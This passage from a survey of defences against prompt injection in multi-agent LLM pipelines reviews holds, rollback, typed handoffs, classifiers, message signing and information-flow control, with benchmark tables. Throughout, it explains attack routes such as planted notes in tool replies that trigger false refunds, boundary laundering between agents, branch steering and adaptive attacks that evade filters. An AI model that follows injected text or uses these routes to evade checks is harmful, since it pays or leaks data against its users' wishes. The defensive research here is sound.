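| The workflow ran out of time | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Emails that got out, of 500 | 0 (0%) | 400 (80%) | 200 (40%) | 300 (60%) |

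Compensation failed because no later action can unsend an email. Restoring a saved state failed when the workflow retried its steps and sent the email again. Atomix let no unwanted emails through and, like all the other methods, delivered all 500 emails that were supposed to go out. Two older techniques also stopped every unwanted email, but they needed more code for each tool.

The fourth row is the closest to an attack, because a check that recognized an injection would reject the email. In that row, every method in the table held the email back, and only an agent with no recovery system sent it. The large differences in other rows apply when the reason to stop appears after the agent has called the email tool, as it does when someone discovers an attack late.

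Staging holds only the actions someone has marked for holding, so the doubts about labels apply to these results too. In a separate test, misclassification let irreversible effects through in 17 of 200 trials. Atomix also provides no protection when a tool bypasses it.

### What a hold cannot detect

Holding an action gives a check time to run, but it does not detect an attack. Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix with 22 actions that had invalid content but raised no technical problem. Atomix released all 22, but released none once they added a check on the content.

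The false refund that Liu and colleagues recorded would probably have passed through Atomix in the same way, because no tool had failed and no record had changed at the wrong moment. A hold would have kept the money in the shop's account during the check, but stopping the refund would still have depended on the check recognizing the false claim. SAFEFLOW, which Mohammadi and colleagues consider the closest system to theirs on safety, also tracks where data came from.

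Holding an action back adds almost no delay. Atomix added about seven microseconds to each step, far less than a typical tool takes to respond. The delay users notice would come from the check.

### What a restored agent leaves behind

Many agent programs save their state from time to time so that they can resume after a failure. Restoring a saved state may not undo everything an injected instruction did, because programs differ in what they save. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 such systems. Some save the conversation and the progress of the task, others save the files in the agent's workspace, and a few save the whole machine, including running programs.

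None of this covers mailboxes, payment services or other remote systems. Zhai and colleagues likewise note that a program can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point but can restore the outside world only in part. If an email with injected instructions made an agent issue a refund, restoring the agent would remove its memory of the payment but leave the money with the thief. The email would also still be in the mailbox, where the agent could read it again.

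Restoring a program to a point just before a payment may also make the approval for that payment usable again, so the agent can pay twice. Wu and colleagues demonstrated such a double payment with the LangGraph framework.

Restoring only part of a program's state creates another danger. Suppose a coding agent removes malware from a project, scans the cleaned files and records that they passed. If someone then restores the old files but keeps the agent's current record, the agent may release the infected version as verified. The files and the record are both genuine, but the scan result no longer matches the files. A pipeline that restores its state therefore needs to repeat its checks before it acts, and it needs a record of outside effects that survives the restoration.

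### Preparing the inverse first

Some actions cannot wait in a queue, because the agent must see their results before it can choose what to do next. An agent repairing a server, for example, has to apply a change to find out whether it worked. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets such actions take effect immediately but requires that there be a way to undo them beforehand.

Each tool in CoAgent has three parts. The first saves whatever an undo would need, the second carries out the action, and the third reverses it. The save comes first because an action can destroy the information needed to reverse it. For example, before an agent deletes a database, CoAgent copies its structure and rows so that the reversing script can rebuild it.

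CoAgent also uses these reversals when changes arrive in the wrong order. It ranks the agents before they start. If an agent's change arrives after changes by lower-ranked agents, CoAgent reverses those changes, starting with the lowest-ranked agent's, makes the late change, and then reapplies the others. This works only for changes made through CoAgent's own tools. In a test with 71 server-maintenance tasks, a separate agent built new tools as needed, and all 12 tools that changed something had a working reversal.

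Lyu and colleagues designed CoAgent to keep agents running at the same time from spoiling one another's work, and did not test it against attackers. It would suit a defence that discovers an injection soon after the action, while the saved material still exists. CoAgent deletes that material when the agent's session ends, so it could not undo an attack discovered the next day.

External mail and payments cannot be undone once sent. CoAgent holds them until every agent ranked ahead has finished. This wait prevents conflicts between agents, but it would not reveal that an attacker had chosen the payee.

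### Waiting until a belief is settled

A pipeline can also hold back an action because of the information it relies on. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, point out that most agent memories treat a statement as true as soon as an agent saves it. For example, an agent might look up an order, note that the customer is due a refund and issue the payment before anyone has checked the note.

MemTX, their memory system, first stores such a note as tentative. It accepts the note as a belief only if the note has enough support, is still current, survives comparison with other entries about the same thing, and doesn't depend on anything since withdrawn. While a tentative note is pending, MemTX blocks irreversible calls such as refunds and returns the reason. The agent can then submit the note for these tests or abandon it, and retry the call.

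The block is broader than the refund example suggests. MemTX blocks a payment while any note is pending, even an irrelevant one, because it does not work out which beliefs the payment depends on. The only exceptions are notes that were already visible when the agent's current work began. A stricter setting also requires at least one belief that has passed every test at the level needed for outside actions, but an unrelated belief can satisfy this requirement.

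If an accepted belief later turns out to be false, MemTX traces what the agents derived from it. It withdraws dependent beliefs, sets aside summaries for rebuilding and marks reversible actions for compensation. It cannot reverse a refund that has already gone out, so it only records the refund as a leaked effect.

Li and colleagues tested MemTX with five models. In 24 simulated refund episodes, no model using it took an irreversible action on a wrong value. With GPT-5.5, the strongest of the five, the memory system that had done best on the main tests led to such actions in a quarter of the episodes. The main comparison used only the weaker form of the block, so the result is due as much to the checks on each note as to the block.

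In a scripted run without a model on a harder set of 56 cases, MemTX failed six. In four of those, a corrupted tool result led to an irreversible action before the agent had submitted any belief for testing. An injected instruction can take a similar path, arriving in a tool's reply and affecting the next call. MemTX also lets a statement with little support pass the first test if its source has enough authority, and it counts trusted tools among such sources. A note planted in a payment service's reply, like the one in the refund attack, might pass the first test this way.

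In another group of cases, an agent copied private material into a shared summary and then acted on it. All five models failed every one of these cases with every memory system tested, including MemTX. MemTX can block such a summary if the agent records which entry it came from. GPT-5.5 copied the text without recording its source, so MemTX could not trace the summary back to the original entry.

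## Checking what one stage hands to the next

Unlike MemTX's tracing, some checks on handoffs don't need a record of where a text came from, because they limit what a message may contain regardless of who influenced it. Other checks look for instructions in the text, compare it with something trusted, or confirm who sent it.

### Fixed fields in place of text

Many of these designs divide the work between two models. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a "dual LLM" pattern, in which a quarantined model reads untrusted material but has no tools, and a privileged model uses tools but never reads that material. In one version, the quarantined model stores its result in a variable that the privileged model can use but not read. For instance, the quarantined model might find an email address in a document, and the privileged model could send a message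 there without seeing the address.

The shop's third stage could not consider why a customer wanted a refund, because a model cannot base a decision on a result it cannot read. To address this, *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the quarantined model return four types of value: whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false answers and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. None of these can hold an attacker's sentence. It also limits the length of lists, because a long list might encode a message.

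The tests covered three agents. For a shopping agent, the quarantined model turned each customer review into two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supported the product and how relevant it was. A calendar agent received standard time slots taken from the other person's emails. A bug-fixing agent received the type of bug and the file and line numbers to look at.

| Agent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, fixed fields | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, fixed fields |
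|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The bug-fixing agent succeeded a third less often, probably because bug reports explain so much in ordinary language. Finding suitable fields for it also took a lot of testing.

Each test used a single attack text, but other wordings would not have fitted into the fields either. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that this protection does not extend to deception. A planted review could still make the quarantined model return two scores of 10 for a poor product. The shopping agent uses the median of each score, so one such review would change little, but a seller who posted dozens could shift the result.

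### Short hints

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) allows free text but limits its length. An Explore Agent reads the untrusted material and sends hints of at most 100 or 200 characters to a Safe Agent, which has the tools. The Explore Agent can see what the Safe Agent has done so far, so each hint needs to cover only the next step. The design relies on the researchers' observation that attacks on the strongest models tend to need long texts. A separate model call also screens each hint for injections.

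On bug-fixing tasks with GPT-5.2, 97 per cent of attacks worked on the undefended agent and none worked on Twin Agent, which also completed slightly more tasks (62.5 per cent against 61.2). Hu and colleagues then designed an attack on their own system, using an automated method to write harmful hints and revise them over 100 rounds. They also planted text in the bug reports telling the Explore Agent to copy a hint word for word. In a separate test, it did so every time.

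In the full test, harmful hints got past the screening in 57 of 232 runs, and in 11 of those (4.7 per cent of all runs) the Safe Agent took the harmful action. When the researchers repeated those 11 runs five times each, the attack never worked again. Success therefore depended partly on chance, which would favour an attacker who can file many bug reports.

A length limit makes persuasion harder but does little against a short lie. "Fraud team approved £900 refund to new account" takes 46 characters.

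### Extracting what the next stage needs

A tool often returns more data than the agent needs, and an attacker can hide instructions in the excess. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) uses a model to remove that excess. Before a tool call, the model specifies the data needed, its format and its limits (such as an age between 0 and 120). After the call, the model extracts the values that fit, and the agent receives only those.

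Extraction doesn't help much when the agent needs a whole email. A second module then shows the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If the model does, the module treats the text as suspect and prompts the model to cut the passage that led to the call.

Yu and colleagues tested both modules together on AgentDojo with three open models. Under the strongest of three attacks, the attack's success rate fell from 22–30 per cent to about 0.5 per cent or less. The agents also became much worse at ordinary tasks. With no attack present, gpt-oss-120b's task completion rate fell from 62 to 48 per cent, and Qwen3-32B's from 84 to 45 per cent.

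Extraction alone did less damage, leaving Qwen3-32B at 64 per cent, but it let 4.5 per cent of the strongest attacks succeed with gpt-oss-120b. It also offers no guarantee, because the extracting model reads the attacker's text.

### A valid field with a false value

Suppose the second stage of the refund pipeline may send only an order number, an amount and a reason code. A customer who has already had his money back writes to say that the refund never arrived. The case note then contains:

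- Order: 20417
- Amount: £38.00
- Reason: refund not received

The order exists, the amount matches the price and the reason is on the list, so the note passes every format check, but the shop may still pay twice.

Extraction has the same weakness. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send a payment to Doctor John. The agent looks up his email address and finds planted text that gives the attacker's address. The address has the right format and the agent calls the right tool, so the defence does not stop the payment. The low attack success rates that Yu and colleagues report are weak evidence about this kind of attack, because AgentDojo mainly tests whether an injection can trigger an unauthorized tool call.

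The shop can reduce the risk by choosing where each value comes from. The email can supply the order number, while a program takes the price from the order database and the status of any earlier refund from the payment processor. An attacker would then have to corrupt the database or the processor's records to falsify those two values.

This happened in the attack that Liu and colleagues recorded, where the false note arrived in the payment tool's reply. Strict extraction might have stopped it. The reply was about one order and the note about another, so an extractor that kept only the first refund's number, amount and status would have dropped the note. A false value in the status field would still have got through.

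### Classifiers that look for instructions

A classifier here is a model, usually a small one, that reads text and scores how likely it is to contain an injection. If the score is above a threshold, the surrounding program withholds the text or stops the task. Developers can add a classifier without changing the agent.

Zhuowen Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared 15 classifiers on tool outputs from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and on BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions. The table shows five of the classifiers. The two columns on harmless outputs use each classifier's default threshold. The three columns on injections use a threshold at which the classifier flags 1 per cent of the harmless text in that benchmark.

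| Classifier | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench | Injections caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
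| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A task stops if the classifier flags any of its outputs, so false alarms on 30 per cent of outputs stopped at least 60 per cent of the tasks. PIGuard gave the harmless reply "Password updated." the highest possible score.

PIGuard's developers trained it on complete BIPIA texts, which explains why it does well on that benchmark. Horizon-Labs's developers used text resembling what agents read, none of it from the three benchmarks. A classifier may therefore score well on a public benchmark only because the benchmark resembles its training data. Teams choosing a classifier would learn more by testing it on their own emails and tool replies.

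A classifier could have difficulty with customers' emails, since an honest customer may write "please ignore my previous email". In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a classifier that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged texts that are attacks. The classifier still flagged about a third of the harmless security-related texts they took from public collections.

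None of the three classifiers that Shire and Kim trained had a threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10 per cent of those texts. Shire and Kim chose the texts for their difficulty, so the classifiers should flag a smaller share of ordinary mail.

Classifiers also miss unfamiliar attacks. The classifier in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) caught 533 of 811 attacks (65.7 per cent) and wrongly flagged 24 of 418 harmless prompts. In repeated runs, every attack it missed was of a type absent from its training data. A false statement about a refund may be even harder to catch, because it need not contain an instruction.

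### Sanitizers and signed messages

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* added four defences to its six-agent system, first separately and then together. One was a sanitizer that checked every message entering or leaving an agent. It compared the message's structure with the expected fields, used a classifier to look for instructions and limited its length.

Another defence was message signing, in which each agent attached a record of the task and the agents that had contributed, along with a cryptographic signature that only the holder of that agent's secret key can produce. The receiving agent verified the signature and set unsigned messages aside. The other two defences limited each agent to the tools its role required and flagged unusual patterns of messages.

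| Defence | User's input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitizing | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Limits on tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Flagging unusual patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

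Sanitizing reduced the success rate of injections in tool outputs from 43 to 9.5 per cent, and signing reduced the success rate of injections between agents from 31 to 2.8 per cent. As expected, signing made no difference to tool outputs, because a planted document doesn't reach an agent as a message from another agent. Sanitizing made no difference to messages between agents, which is harder to explain because the sanitizer examined those too. The sanitizer's classifier had a false positive rate of 2.3 per cent.

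A signature proves which agent sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent was free of an attacker's influence when it wrote the message. If the second stage of the refund pipeline reads a planted email and writes "fraud team has approved £900", it will sign that note like any other.

The researchers credit signing with preventing three of the four kinds of attack on messages, because injected instructions cannot forge a signature. But by their own descriptions, the harmful message in each of these attacks comes from a genuine agent, which could sign it. The fall to 2.8 per cent would make sense if the test messages were not signed with the sender's key, but the researchers do not explain how they inserted them. Signing may therefore do very little against a genuine agent that has accepted a false claim, even if it protects well against forged messages. The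 attached record could help when a genuine agent passes on a false claim, but only if the receiver uses the record to decide what the message may influence.

The overall figures also contain a discrepancy. The researchers report that the four defences together reduced the attack success rate from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent. Weighting the four categories by their number of attack types reproduces the 31.2 per cent for the system without added defences, but gives about 3.2 per cent for the combined defences. The source of the error is unclear, but the published total makes the defences look slightly less effective than the category rates do.

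### Checking what enters memory

A memory check stores or rejects each proposed entry. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) describes such a check for a registry, a shared store that links names to tools and settings. New entries first go into a separate "shadow" copy. A program compares each entry's outputs with trusted outputs for the same inputs, looks for unexpected content (such as a recommendation where a fact belongs) and flags untrusted sources. Entries that pass move into the real registry.

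This method needs trusted outputs from before the attack, so Wang treats its results as an upper limit on what a real system could achieve. Without those outputs, a check has to rely on an entry's content, which is harder for preferences and rules than for facts. A model's training data may contradict a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Lyon, but it would not contradict an instruction to always recommend Python. Similarly, detecting the false rule that refunds under £1,000 need no approval would require comparing it with the shop's written policy.

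Wang planted four types of content in conversations with three models and tracked its influence over 20 turns, with five trials for each combination. Planted preferences still affected every trial at turn 20. In three of the 12 combinations, the content had no effect at first but affected every trial by turn 20, so testing an agent immediately after a memory write can miss the effect.

A model is also poor at reviewing a conversation that has already influenced it. When Wang asked GPT-4o-mini to review its own answers within the same conversation, the planted content appeared just as often. With Claude Sonnet 4, it appeared more often, in 80 per cent of runs instead of 70. A fresh call without the earlier conversation reduced contamination in all eight models tested, by a median of 36.5 per cent.

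### Contamination across four agents

Wang also tested checks at each handoff in a pipeline of four agents: Planner, Executor, Specialist and Validator. All four used GPT-4o-mini, with different instructions and separate contexts. Wang planted content only at the Planner, and another model judged whether each agent's output reflected it.

The experiment had 300 runs, divided equally among three conditions: no check, the shadow-copy check at every boundary, and an anomaly detector with self-adjusting thresholds at every boundary.

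| Check at each boundary | At least one agent contaminated | All four contaminated | Final output contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 39% | 75% |
| Shadow copy with trusted outputs | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Anomaly detector | 60% | 0% | 4% |

Without checks, contamination rose from 40 per cent of runs at the Planner to 47 per cent at the Executor, 72 per cent at the Specialist and 75 per cent at the Validator, the last agent, which was not an effective check despite its name.

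These figures also show that a contaminated handoff can look clean. The final output was contaminated in 75 runs, but the judging model found signs of the planted content in the Planner's output in only 40. In at least 35 runs, then, the planted content affected the result without being detected in the Planner's output. A check that read only that output might have missed it too.

The two boundary checks nearly always kept contamination out of the final output, although at least one agent was still affected in 60 per cent of runs. The shadow copy's perfect result depends on having trusted outputs to compare with, and a shop would have no trusted case note for a new email.

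### Tests with fixed attack texts

Attackers who adapt their text to a filter they know get past it much more often than the fixed texts used in most of these tests. *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, for example, revised its texts to get past the agents' own instructions, but not the defences it added later.

Defenders reply that a filter is only one layer among several. OpenAI calls its input filters a useful but not foolproof first layer, and recommends combining them with fixed fields and approval of tool calls. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends checking every route into an agent, including tool outputs, messages from other agents and text read back from memory. AWS also warns that teams weaken or switch off filters that raise too many false alarms.

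## Tracking untrusted data through the pipeline to the action

In information-flow control, a program labels each piece of data by its source, carries the labels through every later step, and applies a fixed rule before each action. For example, a rule might forbid any payment that a customer's email has influenced, however reasonable the email sounds. Unlike a filter, this method does not depend on recognizing an attack's wording.

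### Labels and rules

A taint label records that data came from, or was influenced by, a given kind of source. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read the data.

When a step combines several pieces of data, the result gets the "join" of their labels, written ⊔, which keeps the stricter value of each:

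- trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted
- {Ann, Bob, Carol} ⊔ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

A summary of a trusted report and an untrusted email is therefore untrusted, and only people who may read both sources may read it.

Untrusted data is harder to track through a language model because it is hard to tell which parts of the input shaped the output. The cautious default is to label everything the model writes with the join of the labels on everything in its input. A single untrusted email then makes all the agent's output untrusted for as long as the email stays in its context.

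Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules for tool calls. The first allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the choice of tool or its arguments. The second allows the agent to send data only to people permitted to read it. Under the second rule alone, an injection could still trigger an email but could not send private data to an outsider.

### A credential passed through three agents

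Suppose a software company has three agents that answer support tickets. The first gathers information, the second rewrites it for customers and the third prepares the email. An attacker submits a ticket asking for the company's connection settings to be sent to an outside address. The settings file contains an access token, which works like a password.

| Step | Integrity of the result | Who may read it |
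|---|---|---|
| The first agent reads the ticket | Untrusted | Anyone |
| It opens the settings file and copies out the token | Untrusted, because the ticket is still in its context | Operations team |
| The second agent rewrites the token as part of a setup guide | Untrusted | Operations team |
| The third agent prepares an email containing the guide | Untrusted | Operations team |

The email breaks both rules. An untrusted ticket influenced the decision to send it, and the recipient is not on the operations team. Even if the second agent encoded the token so that no scan could find it, the labels would be the same. Each step might look acceptable by itself, since support work can involve opening settings files, rewriting text and preparing emails.

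If the email were addressed to someone on the operations team, it would satisfy the second rule but not the first. The company would have to decide whether an email must satisfy both rules or only one.

### Planning before reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Its patterns enforce this by limiting what an agent can do, so none of them suits every task.

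| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it arrives in a result |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
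| Dual LLM | A planner handles values it cannot read, which a model without tools has extracted | Change those values |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and sends untrusted text to models without tools | Change the values the program handles |

A sixth pattern removes the user's request from the context once the model has turned it into a database query. This helps when users paste in text that contains an injection.

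*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which combines the last pattern in the table with labels. A planning model sees only the user's request and tool descriptions, and writes a short program. An interpreter runs the program, and a quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, each value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, which the interpreter can check before a tool call.

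CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs but cannot add a step to it. The guarantee assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system.

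### Hiding data until the agent needs it

FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, lets the planner choose one step at a time. If a tool returns data with a stricter label than the planner's context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model process it. It can also read the variable's contents, but the context then takes on the stricter label, which restricts later actions.

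This allows more precise rules. For example, a rule can require that trusted data determine whether to send a message and to whom, while allowing untrusted text in the body.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with labels and rules | FIDES with rules |
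|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables let FIDES complete some tasks that the rules would otherwise have blocked, except in travel, where GPT-4o often misused the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks.

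The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without rules, and none once the rules were in force. Two of their choices favour that result. They labelled a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but nobody would have a list of attacked fields for a real mailbox. They also reviewed the benchmark's scoring by hand and excluded some apparent successes, including attacks that changed the wording of a result without changing the agent's actions or leaking private data. A shop might care about altered wording if a later stage relied on it.

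FIDES did not include the rules in its planner's instructions, so the planner sometimes opened a variable unnecessarily and lost the ability to act. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) added the rules and labels to those instructions. With o3-mini on AgentDojo, this version completed 59.1 per cent of tasks without asking for human approval, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES.

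### What a fixed plan does not protect

Control-flow integrity limits which actions an agent can take, but not the values passed to them. If the plan is to read today's calendar and email it to the user's manager, a planted calendar entry cannot add a second recipient, but it can change what the manager reads. Labels and rules on the values can stop some of these attacks if the rules cover the altered value.

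In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe another gap, which they call branch steering. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The plan for such an agent needs many branches because the planner cannot see in advance whether a page will have a cookie notice or a login form. An attacker can put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, so that the agent follows the branch for dismissing notices and clicks through to the attacker's site without departing from the plan. Rules are hard to write for these agents because a click, unlike a call to a payment tool, has no fixed meaning.

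Labels can also miss information that a value reveals indirectly. Suppose a program sets a reply to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a secret record exists. If there is no record, the line that makes the change never runs, so the reply keeps its clean label even though "no" reveals that the record doesn't exist. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that CaMeL's tracking misses flows of this kind.

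FIDES has a similar gap. Its formal guarantee, explicit secrecy, covers data copied directly into an output, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

### Labels lost between agents

CaMeL's guarantee applies to one agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that it can fail in a pipeline even if every agent runs CaMeL. They built a system in which an orchestrator gets data from a database agent and passes it to a notification agent. The user asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

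The first two agents' plans did not change, because their planning models never received the planted text. The orchestrator then included the summary in its message to the notification agent. That agent treats messages from the orchestrator as its user's request, so its planning model received the planted instruction as trusted text and added the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy with at least two agents and one untrusted tool has some request for which untrusted data can alter the overall plan.

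Multi-CaMeL splits each handoff into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and variables, which the planner can use but not read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their labels when they are handed off. The orchestrator would therefore write "send the provided content to the provided recipient" and pass the summary as a variable.

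The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All the attacks that got past CaMeL in individual agents used boundary laundering. These attacks were rare, but their goals came from a benchmark for single agents, and an attacker who knew about the weakness could target it. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, but that may also be because the attacks were old.

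On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance work, running CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by a further 0.85 points for the strongest two. Most failures occurred because the agent had fixed its plan before seeing the data and could not add a step it later needed.

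Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without rules on data values, so the results cover changes to the plan but not false values inside it. Multi-CaMeL also misses the same indirect flows as CaMeL, and its guarantee applies only when each agent takes instructions from a single parent.

### SafeFlow's five stages

CaMeL and FIDES restrict what planners can see. Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SafeFlow*, instead let agents communicate freely and check the path that led to each irreversible action. (Their system is separate from the similarly named SAFEFLOW that Mohammadi and colleagues discuss.)

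1. **Intent taint annotation.** A model, a list of telltale phrases and a check of the tools involved assign labels to the user's request.
2. **Planning and taint propagation.** A model divides the request into subtasks. A program builds a graph of the tasks, messages and tool calls, copies labels along its connections and holds back irreversible actions.
3. **Context reconstruction.** For each point in the graph, a model gathers the relevant evidence from messages, retrieved text and tool records into fixed fields.
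4. **Global validation.** A program applies the rules to the whole workflow and decides whether to release each held action.
5. **Attribution-aware decision.** The system records which path and labels led to the decision, then carries out or discards the held actions.

The standard version has seven labels. "Sensitive read" and "credential access" mark protected sources. "External send", "privileged execution", "code execution" and "destructive write" mark risky actions. "Prompt override" marks input that could redirect the planner or change which tools an agent may use.

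SafeFlow releases a held action only if the user's legitimate task requires it, its target is authorized for that task, and it matches no forbidden pattern, such as a path from a protected source to an external send. Otherwise, labels stay attached, and a model's explanation alone cannot remove them.

Dai and colleagues illustrate this with a request to read a configuration file, extract a token and email it out. One agent reads the file, another rewrites the token and a third prepares the email. The labels "sensitive read" and "credential access" stay with the token through to the email. Sending the email adds the label "external send", and SafeFlow blocks the email.

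In that example, the user makes the harmful request, so the first stage can label the danger immediately. In an indirect injection, the user's request is harmless, so the labels must come from the retrieved text and the tools. A missing connection in the graph or a missed label can let the action through.

### SafeFlow's results

Dai and colleagues tested SafeFlow on 110 cases from each of four benchmarks, using DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp for the parts that need a model. Only ASB primarily tests prompt injection. The other three mostly measure whether agents carry out harmful requests, so they are weaker evidence about how SafeFlow handles injected instructions.

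| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, SafeFlow | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, SafeFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB (prompt injection) | 71.8% | 11.8% | 96.5% | 92.4% |
| AgentHarm (harmful tool use) | 62.7% | 12.7% | 94.8% | 90.1% |
| RedCode (risky code) | 68.2% | 9.1% | 93.6% | 88.9% |
| SafeArena (harmful web tasks) | 74.6% | 17.3% | 95.2% | 90.8% |

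GuardAgent and AegisLLM, two defences that examine the prompt and the pending action, let 38.2 and 36.4 per cent of attacks succeed on ASB, respectively. They also completed fewer harmless tasks than SafeFlow. The comparison supports tracking the whole path, although SafeFlow used records of earlier messages and tool calls that the other two were not designed to read.

The researchers also reworded the harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safety training. This raised the average attack success rate against SafeFlow across the benchmarks from 12.7 per cent to between 19.1 and 32.3 per cent, depending on the technique. Attacks designed to hide the evidence SafeFlow relies on, for example by disguising a tool or its target, succeeded in 20.9 to 24.5 per cent of cases.

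Much of the protection comes from carrying labels across handoffs. When only three of the seven labels could pass between agents, average attack success rose from 12.7 to 22.8 per cent. Expanding the set to 14 labels lowered attack success from 12.7 to 8.9 per cent but raised the false-block rate from 5.9 to 7.4 per cent. The larger set includes "financial transfer", which a refund pipeline would need because none of the standard seven specifically covers payments.

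### When untrusted data is part of the job

A shop's refund pipeline cannot avoid untrusted data, because each case begins with a customer's email. If the shop labels that email untrusted and forbids any payment it influences, no customer can get a refund by email.

The false refund that Liu and colleagues recorded, which began with a note in a payment tool's reply, shows how hard it is to avoid blocking either too little or too much. If the shop labels such replies trusted, the label gives no reason to block the false refund. If it labels them untrusted and lets them taint the agent's context, the rule blocks the false refund but also any legitimate refund later in the run. Liu and colleagues conclude that a system shouldn't block an action just because the action depends on data an attacker could reach.

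How much this matters depends on the task. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent must read a tool's result to know what to do next. It had to in 5 per cent of office tasks, 44 per cent of banking tasks and 43 per cent of Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks involved reading a file and following the instructions in it, which the rules should prevent.

Kolluri and colleagues tested web agents asked to post a comment or upvote a post. The agents did not need to read what other people had written, so hiding it did not interfere with the tasks. With that text hidden, no attack succeeded and no action needed approval. Against undefended agents, between 15 and 61 per cent of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and site.

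Labels also accumulate, which is called "label creep." Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it without language models in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They distributed tasks of 20 tool calls among agents, let some calls introduce sensitive data, and never removed a label. They measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran in an agent that already carried the sensitive-data label.

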